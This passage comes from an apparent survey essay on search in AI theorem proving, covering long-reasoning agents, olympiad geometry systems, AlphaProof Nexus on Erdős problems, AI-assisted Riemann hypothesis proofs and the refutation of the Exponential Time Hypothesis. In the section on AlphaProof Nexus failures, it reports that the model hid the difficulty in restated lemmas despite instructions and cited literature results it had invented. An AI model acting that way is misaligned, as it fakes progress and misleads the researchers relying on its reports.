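Such an agent can search without a separate program to manage a tree. For the short theorem about n, m and k, it might write that it will try induction on n, notice that the assumption is too weak, and go back to try k. It has then explored two branches, as a tree search would, but recorded them in its text. It can return to an abandoned branch thousands of words later.

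*Compile to Compress* (2026) makes the comparison explicit for repeated attempts at a proof. Starting afresh widens the tree, while repairing a failed attempt deepens it. The paper's simplest strategy chooses at random, giving a fresh start the same chance as repairing any one of the earlier failures, so on average only seven or eight of 1,000 attempts would start from scratch.

The ability to go back matters a lot in long proofs. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.9. Independent attempts at the whole proof would succeed about once in 1.4 billion tries. If the model could detect and redo each wrong step before continuing, it would need only about 222 steps. In practice, Lean identifies steps that break the rules, but not legal steps that lead nowhere. The model has to detect those itself, so its written doubts about an approach serve as a value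 function.

Text can also record why an attempt failed. AlphaProof's network receives only the current goals, whereas an agent can read earlier error messages and avoid repeating a mistake. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) gives one example, chosen to illustrate the benefit, in which an agent without a record of its failures used up all 31 rounds. With the record, the agent identified a recurring error, changed its approach and finished in round nine.

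A model that searches in writing may return to a failed idea in different words, whereas a tree program can detect that two branches have reached the same position. The model may also dismiss a good idea as hopeless and never return to it. Lean can't catch this mistake, though it does reject false proofs.

Some systems still use explicit search, now over whole proofs. *VERITAS* (2026) builds a tree from the valid beginnings of rejected proofs, much as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 did. In *MaxProof* (Chen, 2026), one model writes a population of proofs, checks and improves them, and picks a winner through a tournament. The system scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO, the threshold for gold. The success of long reasoning doesn't show that it needs less computation than tree search, because the models also differ in size and training.

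Long reasoning makes the amount of search harder to measure because text has no obvious equivalent of a node expansion. Even the number of rounds can be a misleading measure. On one algebra problem, the agent in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* finished in seven rounds instead of the 21 it needed with an older search tool, and the cost fell from $10.82 to $3.24. On an olympiad problem, it needed three rounds instead of six, but the cost rose from about 42 cents to 54.

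## Olympiad geometry: learned against hand-written heuristics

In the Metamath proof of 3 + 2 = 5, the hard part was thinking of 4 + 1, which doesn't appear in the goal. Many proofs in plane geometry similarly need an auxiliary construction, a point or line missing from the original problem. Once the figure is complete, a program can usually work out everything its rules imply within seconds or minutes, without guidance. Researchers can therefore leave the deduction unchanged, vary only how the program chooses constructions, and see how many more problems it solves.

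### One added point

If a triangle has AB = AC, its angles at B and C are equal. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this as an example of a theorem that a deduction engine cannot prove from the original three points. If we add D, the midpoint of BC, triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, because AB = AC, BD = CD and AD is shared. The triangles are therefore congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal.

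Whether a proof needs an extra point depends on the available rules. The ancient mathematician Pappus proved the same theorem without one, by comparing triangle ABC with its own mirror image, ACB.

Trinh and colleagues' engine has two parts. One applies geometric rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". The other writes equal angles, lengths and ratios as linear equations and looks for new equalities that follow from them. The two parts take turns until neither finds a new fact. A fixed set of points allows only finitely many such facts, so the process always ends.

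The choice of new points has no such limit. Ten points in general position have 45 lines through pairs of them, and these lines cross at 630 new points. Three of those can be chosen in about 41 million ways. At two seconds per engine run, one processor would need more than two and a half years to test them all. Midpoints, perpendiculars and circles add many more options, and so does each new point.

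### AlphaGeometry

Few geometry proofs exist in a form that programs can check, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own to train AlphaGeometry. They drew nearly a billion random figures and ran the deduction engine on each. One figure contained a triangle ABC, the point H where two of its altitudes cross, and the feet of those altitudes, D and E. The engine deduced that HA is perpendicular to BC. The theorem can be stated without D and E, but the proof uses them, so they became a training example of an auxiliary construction. In three days on 100,000 processors, the team produced 100 million different theorems, nine million of which needed such constructions.

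A language model with 151 million weights was trained to write these proofs, then trained further on the nine million. When AlphaGeometry works on a problem, the model only proposes constructions, and the engine does the deduction. In each round, the model proposes 32 constructions for each figure, and the engine runs on each result. If the engine finds no proof, the program keeps the 512 figures to which the model assigns the highest probability and starts another round, for up to 16 rounds. This method, called beam search, can test up to about 230,000 figures per problem. Unlike Levin tree search, it never returns to an option it has dropped.

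The researchers tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO problems from since 2000. They left out geometric inequalities and combinatorial geometry, which the system's language cannot express. An average gold medallist would score 25.9 on these problems, with partial marks counted as fractions of a problem.

| System | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
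| Engine with hand-written construction rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry with 20% of the training data | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry with a beam of 8 | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry with only two rounds | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry trained only on proofs with constructions | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, complete | 25 |

Learning helped the engine solve 11 more problems, compared with four for hand-written rules, even though the rules ran on 250 processors for an hour and a half to roughly match AlphaGeometry's computation. The gap was much smaller on 231 mostly easier problems, where AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the hand-written rules solved 92.2%. A general language model was a poor substitute for the specialised one. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which mostly solved problems that needed at most one construction.

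AlphaGeometry can test at most about 3,900 figures with a beam of 8, or 1,056 if it is limited to two rounds instead. Each of these smaller searches still solved 21 problems, only four fewer than the full search, so most of the full search went towards solving those four.

### AlphaGeometry 2

In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) improved every part of the system. The new language covers 88% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. The new engine finished a 25-problem speed test in 3.4 seconds, compared with 1,180 for the old one. The training set grew to 300 million theorems, half of them with auxiliary constructions.

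The new engine also allows one point to have two names. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and we want to prove that X lies on a certain circle. It may be easier to construct a point X′ where line a meets the circle, and then prove that X′ lies on b. Since a and b meet at only one point, X′ and X are the same point, so X lies on the circle.

The new language models, based on Gemini, receive more information before they propose a construction: the facts the engine has already proved, those that would also follow if the goal were true, and others that appear true when measured on an accurate drawing.

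AlphaGeometry 2 solved all 30 of the original problems. On a set of 50 that covers every IMO geometry problem from those 25 years, it solved 42. The first version solved 27, and an average gold medallist would score 40.9. AlphaGeometry 2 runs several kinds of search tree at once, and they share any facts they prove about the original figure. A single tree solved 38. Its best settings, a beam of 128 and four rounds, allow at most about 9,200 figures, 25 times fewer than the first AlphaGeometry could test. A larger beam did not solve more problems.

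Without search, however, the models were weak. Of 26 problems that needed constructions, they solved two with only their most probable proposal and nine with 32 proposals but no search tree. A single tree solved 22 more problems than the engine alone. The search can still be quick. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaGeometry 2 solved the 2024 IMO geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving its translation. The solution needed one extra point, placed on a given line to form a right angle.

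### Wu's method

Algebra can remove the need for constructions altogether. Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, gives the points coordinates and turns the theorem into polynomial equations. In the triangle with AB = AC, put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y). The assumption AB = AC becomes

c(2x − c) = 0,

and the equality of the angles becomes

y(c − 2x) = 0.

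Multiplying the left side of the second equation by c gives −y times the left side of the first. The conclusion therefore follows if c is not zero, that is, if B and C are different points. Wu's method does this kind of elimination step by step for larger systems and also finds the conditions, such as c ≠ 0, that rule out degenerate figures.

Wu's method doesn't require guessing constructions, but its polynomials can become enormous. Trinh and colleagues reported that it solved 10 of the 30 problems, with a limit of 48 hours each. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) used it to solve 15 on a laptop with a five-minute limit. Fourteen took less than five seconds and one took three minutes. Their software could not express four of the other problems, and the laptop ran out of memory on the rest.

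Sinha and colleagues then ran Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's engine and counted a problem as solved if either succeeded. The pair solved 21 problems without any learning, compared with an average silver medallist's 22.9. Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, bringing their combined total to 27. Much of the apparent need for learned constructions was therefore specific to one style of proof.

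### Construction rules without a network

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) posed a stronger challenge in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*. Their system, HAGeo, uses the same style of deduction as AlphaGeometry but has no neural network. It measures an accurate drawing to find candidates for auxiliary points, such as a point where three lines meet, or a midpoint, reflection or foot of a perpendicular that happens to fall on another line or circle. For example, if the point where a triangle's altitudes meet is reflected through the midpoint of a side, the resulting point lies on the circle through the three corners. HAGeo can detect this from the drawing without using the theorem.

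In each attempt, HAGeo chooses randomly among these candidates for up to six rounds, mixes in some purely random constructions, and then runs the engine once. With 4,096 attempts per problem on 64 processor cores, it solved 28 of the 30 IMO problems. The engine solved 15 on its own and 25 with purely random constructions.

Duan and colleagues count AlphaGeometry's score as 24 because they found that one of its published proofs assumes without justification that three points lie on a line. Random constructions therefore did slightly better than the original learned system.

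The researchers also collected 409 olympiad problems that users of a Chinese mathematics app had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.47, compared with 2.85 for the 30 IMO problems.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | Random, 8,192 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 128 | 149 |
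| 3–4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 69 | 93 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 18 | 36 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 218 | 287 |

### A small search or a good rule?

HAGeo may succeed because the search was always smaller than it looked, an explanation supported by the success of random constructions on the IMO problems. A useless point slows the engine down but never invalidates a proof, whereas a bad push in Sokoban can make the level unsolvable. A program can therefore add six points at once and test all 64 combinations in a single run.

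This works well only when a proof needs few constructions. Suppose each point a proof needs has a 1% chance of coming up on each draw. If the proof needs one point, about 6% of six-point attempts will include it. If it needs three, only about one attempt in 8,700 will include all three. A guide that made each point four times as likely would find the single point almost four times as often, but would find the set of three more than 50 times as often.

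The other explanation is that HAGeo's rules are themselves intuition, written down by people instead of learned by a network. The comparison with random constructions also supports this, because both used the same engine. HAGeo solved 263 problems with 2,048 attempts, while random choice solved 218 with four times as many. The advantage grew with difficulty, as the calculation would suggest. With the same number of attempts, the rules solved 11% more of the easiest problems than random choice did, and more than twice as many of those rated 4 to 5.

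I think both explanations are right, but for different problems. Many of the 30 IMO problems needed little search once the engine was fast. On harder problems, good guidance mattered a lot, and a few rules provided much of it. People learned from experience that coincidences in a figure are worth investigating, but a program can apply that idea to figures nobody has seen. AlphaGeometry 2's models receive much the same information in their input and have to learn which coincidences matter.

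Learning can also add a great deal to a good engine. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, built TongGeometry and tested it on 225 olympiad problems. Its engine alone solved 101, one fewer than the complete AlphaGeometry. A learned policy raised TongGeometry's score to 177, and a value function that estimates the number of remaining steps raised it to 183. The test may favour TongGeometry somewhat, because the test problems came from the same pool that the researchers used to guide the generation of training data. On the 30 IMO problems, TongGeometry solved 28 with the policy and all 30 with the value function added. Each problem took at most 38 minutes on a machine with 32 cores and one consumer graphics card.

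A more recent learned system needs far fewer geometry examples. In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) used only 13,000 examples to train a general reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Their agent, InternGeometry, solved 44 of the 50 IMO problems, two more than AlphaGeometry 2. It can propose both new points and intermediate facts for the engine to prove, and it did much worse when restricted to points. Its search was still large, with up to 256 attempts per problem and up to 200 steps in each.

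### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

The comparison should above all have used the same engine for both systems, but Duan and colleagues ran AlphaGeometry on its own engine and HAGeo on another. Both systems got roughly the same number of engine runs on the 409 problems. AlphaGeometry's engine cannot give one point two names, and it took 43 seconds on average on the IMO problems, compared with 1.75 for HAGeo's, so the limit of 60 seconds per run may have cut some of AlphaGeometry's attempts short. Duan and colleagues also reduced AlphaGeometry's beam from 512 to 16 so that it would finish on their machine. HAGeo's lead of 86 problems therefore reflects its better rules, its better engine and AlphaGeometry's smaller search.

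Trinh and colleagues compared learning with hand-written rules using the same engine, which solved 25 problems with learning and 18 with the rules. But the rules were fixed templates, such as adding a particular midpoint whenever two others were present, and did not involve checking the drawing for coincidences.

AlphaGeometry 2 and HAGeo allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because their engines both solve 15 of the 30 IMO problems without constructions. With a single search tree, AlphaGeometry 2 solves 28, as many as HAGeo. The tie is weak evidence of how they compare on harder problems, because both systems are close to the maximum score.

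None of these studies ran random choice, HAGeo's rules and a trained network on the same engine. A better test would do that, with the same translated problems and the same limits on engine runs, points per run and time. It would use new problems with a wide range of difficulty, and people would check the proofs, since an error in the engine can make a false proof look valid.

Training computation should be counted separately, because the amount per use depends on how often people use the system. Generating AlphaGeometry's training data took 7.2 million processor-hours. HAGeo's time limit of 1.5 hours on 64 cores is 96 core-hours, so the same computation would cover about 75,000 HAGeo runs at that limit. HAGeo needed no training, but its rules rely on what people had already learned about geometry, which is much harder to measure in processor-hours.

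## Open problems: AlphaProof Nexus and the Riemann hypothesis

An olympiad problem has a known solution, short enough for a good student to find in a few hours. The statement of an open problem may be false, or its proof may need theory that nobody has developed. On well-known open problems, mathematicians have already tried the steps that looked most promising to them. If those steps fail, a guide trained to imitate mathematicians may give the right step a very low probability.

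### Proof sketches with gaps

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system for attempting open problems in Lean. Each attempt starts from a file that states the theorem and has the command `sorry` in place of a proof, which makes Lean temporarily accept the gap. A file with such gaps is called a proof sketch. The system may add definitions, lemmas and proof steps but may not change the theorem. If the problem is a yes-or-no question, the system also chooses the answer.

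In the basic agent, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the sketch, Lean compiles it, and any error messages go into the model's next turn. A conversation made up of these turns is called an episode. If gaps remain at the end, the model adds a comment to the file with lessons from the attempt, and a new episode starts from that file. Several copies of the agent can run at once without sharing information, and all of them stop when one completes a proof.

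The full agent can also send gaps to AlphaProof, which tries to prove or disprove each one with a short tree search, typically 400 simulations. The agent stores the result for every gap that AlphaProof settles, so none of its ten copies has to settle the same gap again. The copies also share a pool of sketches. An unfinished proof has no objective score, so a less expensive model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks seven sketches at a time by how promising they look, and these rankings are used to give each sketch an Elo rating. A selection formula borrowed from Go then picks a starting point for the next episode from the 64 highest-rated sketches, with a bonus for those the agent has seldom tried.

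One episode of the full agent can include up to 90 edits and five calls to AlphaProof. The researchers stopped each search after 3,000 episodes, so the agent could make up to 270,000 edits per problem.

### Nine problems out of 353

The mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators posed more than 1,200 problems that are now in an online catalogue. A public collection had Lean versions of 353 open ones, and the full agent solved nine (2.5%). Two of the nine are parts of a question from 1970 about sets in which no number divides the sum of two larger ones. Two others are variants of the catalogue's main problems, and one of these two did not come from Erdős.

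The agent did better on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, proving 44 of 492, or 9%. Gemini had translated the conjectures into Lean. To catch mistranslations, the researchers required the agent to first prove that each sequence's Lean definition gave the correct opening terms, and people reviewed the results.

Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computation. That figure leaves out the 344 failures, which together used about a million episodes. If every attempt had cost $300, the total, including failures, would have been nearly $12,000 for each of the nine proofs. The true average per proof was probably higher, because failed searches ran to the limit and successful ones stopped early.

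The researchers then tried simpler systems on the nine solved problems.

| System | Solved out of nine |
|---|---|
| Full agent | 9 |
| Basic agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 |
| Basic agent with either of two smaller Gemini models | 0 |
| AlphaProof alone, with tree search | 0 |

The full agent's better-organised search made it two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on two of the harder problems, numbers 125 and 138, but it was about twice as expensive on the other problems for which the paper compares costs in detail. Replacing the language model with a smaller one left all nine problems unsolved.

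The researchers tested the basic agent only on the nine problems that the full agent had already solved, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. A search using Gemini 3.1 Pro was already known to be able to solve all nine, and the basic agent had 100 attempts at each. Nobody knows how it would have done on the other 344 problems. It might have solved some that the full agent missed, or fewer than nine in total if it had faced the whole set with the same budget.

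### How the agent split problem 125

Problem 125 concerns two sets of whole numbers. Set A contains the numbers whose digits in base 3 are all 0 or 1, and set B contains the numbers with the same property in base 4. Mathematicians had asked since 1996 whether sums of one number from each set make up a positive share of all whole numbers. (The Lean version at first used the wrong kind of density. The agent's proof of that version exposed the ambiguity, and it then solved the corrected one, which asks whether the share stays above some positive level as we count further and further.)

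In the example that Tsoukalas and colleagues print, the agent chose the answer "no" and wrote a sketch with several gaps. AlphaProof worked on them for ten minutes. It proved the statements about the sizes of the sets but not the main claim, that the share has no positive lower limit. Gemini described this claim as "too monolithic" and split it into three lemmas:

1. Some powers of 3 and 4 lie very close together.
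2. At such a point, the sums leave a gap.
3. The main claim follows from these two facts.

After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved everything that remained in under three minutes.

A small case shows why these lemmas help. The powers 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 are fairly close. The largest member of A below 243 is 121 (11111 in base 3), and the largest member of B below 256 is 85 (1111 in base 4), which together make 206. Any larger sum must use a member of A of at least 243 or a member of B of at least 256, so no number from 207 to 242 is such a sum. Whenever a power of 3 and a power of 4 nearly coincide at some number N, about a sixth of the numbers below N fall in such a gap.

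The gap repeats above N. Larger members of A and B consist of a multiple of the big power plus a small remainder, so the sums fall into blocks of length N, and the last sixth of each block is empty. If the two powers are close enough, this pattern continues for a long way. Closer pairs of powers exist at larger scales, and each pair removes about a sixth of what is left. After 25 pairs, only about 1% of the numbers remain, and more pairs can make the share as small as we like.

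The three lemmas served the same purpose as stages in Sokoban, because AlphaProof could search for each proof separately. But the language model first had to supply the idea of comparing powers of 3 with powers of 4. After that, a short tree search was enough for the rest.

### Lemmas as hard as the theorem

Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined the highest-rated sketches for a random sample of problems that the agent failed to solve. Many of these sketches had moved the whole difficulty into a single lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, so proving the rest was easy but made no progress. The model continued to do this even after the researchers explicitly told it not to.

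Other sketches relied on lemmas that the model described as established results from the literature, but the researchers looked for these results and found that the model had invented them. Neither kind of sketch could pass as a proof in Lean, because each still contained a `sorry`, but Lean could not stop the agent from using its budget on them.

These failures suggest that the search lacked a reliable value function. The ranking model was instructed to distinguish routine gaps from gaps that hide the main idea, and to mark down the second kind. Yet sketches with these hidden difficulties ranked highest. Either the ranking model failed to detect them or the pool contained nothing better. Counting gaps would not help, because a sketch with one impossible gap would score better than a sketch with ten routine ones.

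People can sometimes supply the missing direction. One question on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems is whether two families of functions are the same. The agent settled a version with real numbers, but Green had meant complex numbers. The researchers' numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample based on a group with three elements, and the agent proved that it worked. The candidate gave the agent a definite statement to prove, so it no longer had to search for an example.

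### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … extended to almost all complex numbers s. The hypothesis is that every zero of this function, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, lies on the line where the real part of s is ½. The zeros determine how irregularly the primes are distributed. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by not much more than √x.

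The quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that the real parts stay below some fixed number less than 1. If that number were 0.9, the error could be around x⁰·⁹. For x = 10²⁰, that is 10¹⁸, compared with 10¹⁰ for √x. Number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this weaker version.

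OpenAI announced an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October 2026, among 377 new results. Number theorists have since worked through the argument that the search found. It connects existing concepts, although mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, who had developed some of the techniques with Radziwiłł, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

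Even when all the necessary techniques are known, the search is still large, because techniques, like the lemmas in a library, can be combined in an enormous number of ways. Poincaré described invention as choice, and that description fits this proof well. The model had presumably learned about the relevant techniques from published work, and its achievement was to choose ones that people had not realized would work together.

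### Alpöge, Claude and the full hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37 and so on. He released about 17 million lines of Lean but no written proof.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's main library. Dozens of people compiled the proof's code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. One checker processed nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, according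 to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement describing the discovery. By his account, Alpöge set the direction by combining two quite different ideas from a toy setting, a simpler problem where a similar argument works. He then guided the work to the matching situation in the real problem. He credits Claude with dozens of later steps that amazed him.

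His main example builds on a method by Sergei Stepanov. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, mathematicians used this method to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. It uses polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point. A nonzero polynomial of degree 1,000 in one variable has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions. If it vanishes ten times over at every solution of some equation, that equation has at most 100 solutions, and more repetitions would lower this limit further.

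Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. The toy setting led Alpöge to consider chains of theta lifts, operations that turn a highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift would stand in for one more repetition. Claude suggested that for a sum over primes up to X, the chain should have about √X lifts, or about a thousand for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, so they would likely have given it a very low probability.

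*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, a 2026 guide to the Lean code, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood transformations. The estimate puts an upper limit on certain sums over primes. Analysis then shows that any zero to the right of the critical line would break this limit, and a symmetry of the zeta function rules out zeros to the left. Lean accepted both transformations in the guide's separate check, which took the estimate as an assumption.

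A sketch containing only those later stages would have resembled the failures in AlphaProof Nexus, with a valid argument that relied on one very hard lemma. Unlike the lemmas in those failures, this one gave the search something new to work with, and Alpöge and Claude went on to prove it. A model that ranks such sketches has to estimate whether the lemma is any easier to prove than the theorem, which may take as much insight as the proof itself.

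### A long proof and an unknown amount of search

The 17 million lines are weak evidence of how much search the discovery took. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and other Anthropic researchers, working with Claude, published a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this version proves identical statements and passed all his checks. A version written for human readers has about 300,000 lines.

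Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the central argument made up only 6.6% of the original code and that the rest built tools, including much established theory that Lean's library lacked. Rewriting the proof shortened it by more than 99%, while deleting unused code would have saved at most about 8%. The central argument alone had been about fifteen times as long as the whole rewritten proof. Some commentators cited a written version of more than 250,000 pages, a number that Alpöge later said was a joke, according to Le Fil IA's *« C'était une blague »* (2026).

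The bound for Levin tree search shows why a proof's length can be a poor guide to how much search is needed to find it. Apart from the factor for depth, a thousand routine steps with a probability of 0.999 each multiply the bound by less than three, while ten surprising steps with a probability of 1% each multiply it by 10²⁰. The difficulty of finding a very long proof can therefore come from only a few choices.

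To estimate how much search this proof took, we would need to know about the failed attempts. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November, and lists the ideas that led to the proof. Neither he nor Anthropic has published a record of abandoned approaches, the amount of text Claude generated or the computation it used. Those six weeks could have included a few dozen attempts or a vast number running in parallel.

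Zador argues in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Claude's approach looks like Deep Blue's brute force in chess. His atlas uses automatic analysis of the text and code to measure how many fields of mathematics a finished proof draws on. A wide range of fields is evidence of broad knowledge, but it does not show how many alternatives Claude tried. Since the possible steps in a proof are unlimited, Claude must have ignored nearly all of them, however much computation it used.

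Human guidance is just as hard to measure. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge's account supports a large role for his early choices. If Claude would rarely have chosen the same toy setting, that choice may have removed more search than any later step. But testing Marcus's claim would require giving Claude only the statement of the hypothesis, and nobody has published such a test. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) was more cautious and could not tell how much of the success came from Alpöge's skill and how much from better models and more computation.

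Persiflage compared the discovery to taking a book off a shelf in the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book, and later agreed with a reader that this left out Alpöge's agency. The comparison also leaves out how hard it is to find the right book when almost every book is nonsense.

### Famous problems and the unsolved majority

People who hear only about solved problems may overestimate a guide, because a system that attempts thousands of problems will solve the ones that happen to suit it. This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky points out that people had named it in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, more often than any other problem. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035.

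The proof also shows that a long history of human failure is only weak evidence that the search for a proof cannot be shrunk. Zador recalls that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao thought such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a previously unknown connection between areas. As far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. Judging how new its connections are will take longer. Maier wrote in late November that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole argument, and Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide still lacks a full written proof for thirteen of the argument's steps.

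To estimate how often a guide succeeds, we need a list of problems fixed in advance, with the failures counted, rather than one famous success. The Erdős set is such a list. The 2.5% success rate on it is for a particular model with a particular budget in May 2026, and later models may do much better. The successes were concentrated in areas where Lean's library is well developed and problems often split into manageable parts. Tsoukalas and colleagues said at the time that most Erdős problems remained out of reach.

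With a better guide, some of the 344 unsolved problems might not need an enormous search. As with constructions in geometry, better guidance helps most when a proof needs several unlikely ideas. If a proof needs three in the same episode and a model has a 1% chance of producing each, a search of 3,000 episodes will almost certainly fail. If the chance of each is 10%, the search will succeed about 95% of the time. This effect may explain why the smaller Gemini models solved none of the nine problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved with the same loop.

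## 3-SAT: a refuted hardness hypothesis and the search that remains

Almost three weeks after announcing its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI announced that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This conjecture concerns 3-SAT, the form of SAT in which each clause lists at most three conditions. It had long been the usual reason for thinking that some searches take exponential time whatever method one uses.

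### One problem that stands for many

A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false, and at least one condition in every clause must hold. An example is

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z) and (x or not y or not z).

Setting x to true and y to false satisfies all three clauses, whatever z is. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and a search that sets one variable at a time has a branching factor of two and a depth of n.

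In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin (the Levin of Levin tree search) showed that any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can be translated into SAT. For example, we can encode whether a Sokoban level has a solution of at most 40 moves by using variables for statements such as "after move 7 there is a box on this square" and clauses that exclude illegal moves. Gödel's question about proofs of a given length translates in the same way. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) lists chip design, scheduling and cryptography among the practical sources of such formulas.

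### What the hypothesis ruled out

Even a simple rule reduces the search for every 3-SAT formula. In a clause (a or b or c), either a is true, or a is false and b is true, or both are false and c is true. A program that branches on these three cases sets one, two or three variables. Its work on n variables satisfies W(n) = W(n − 1) + W(n − 2) + W(n − 3), which grows like 1.84ⁿ. A better branching rule from 1985, which Cook (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, reduces this to about 1.62ⁿ. The best methods before October 2026, which make random choices, took about 1.31ⁿ steps. For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10¹¹ steps instead of the 10³⁰ needed to try every assignment.

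Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi hypothesized in 1999 that such improvements have a limit. They proposed that, for some constant c greater than zero, every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. The effective branching factor would then never fall below 2ᶜ, which is greater than one. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems relied on this hypothesis, according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026).

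### Two refutations

OpenAI and Anthropic published separate refutations within about a day of each other, both with Lean proofs. Each algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula in at most about

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

steps, where C is a constant. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives this bound for OpenAI's algorithm, which also works for clauses of any fixed length. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the effective branching factor approaches one and the hypothesis is false.

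Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also measures the effort behind the discovery, a figure missing for the Riemann hypothesis. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input, using 14 million tokens of output, or roughly ten million words. This count excludes training, and Anthropic does not say how many other attempts failed.

OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, to lead the checking, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. 许 reports that Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before publication. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary one of 18 pages, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

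### Splitting a formula that does not split

Suppose a formula has 100 variables in two groups of 50, and no clause contains variables from both. We can count the solutions for each group and multiply the counts, which takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split like this, because whichever two groups we choose, a large share of the clauses contain variables from both.

OpenAI's main algorithm, on which Kintali based his simplified proof, gets around this with algebra. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain it with the formula

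(x or y) and (y or z).

Five of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, but we can't find that number by treating the clauses separately, because they share the variable y. If we write true as 1 and false as 0, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. For each assignment, we multiply the values of the two clauses, and the eight products add up to 5.

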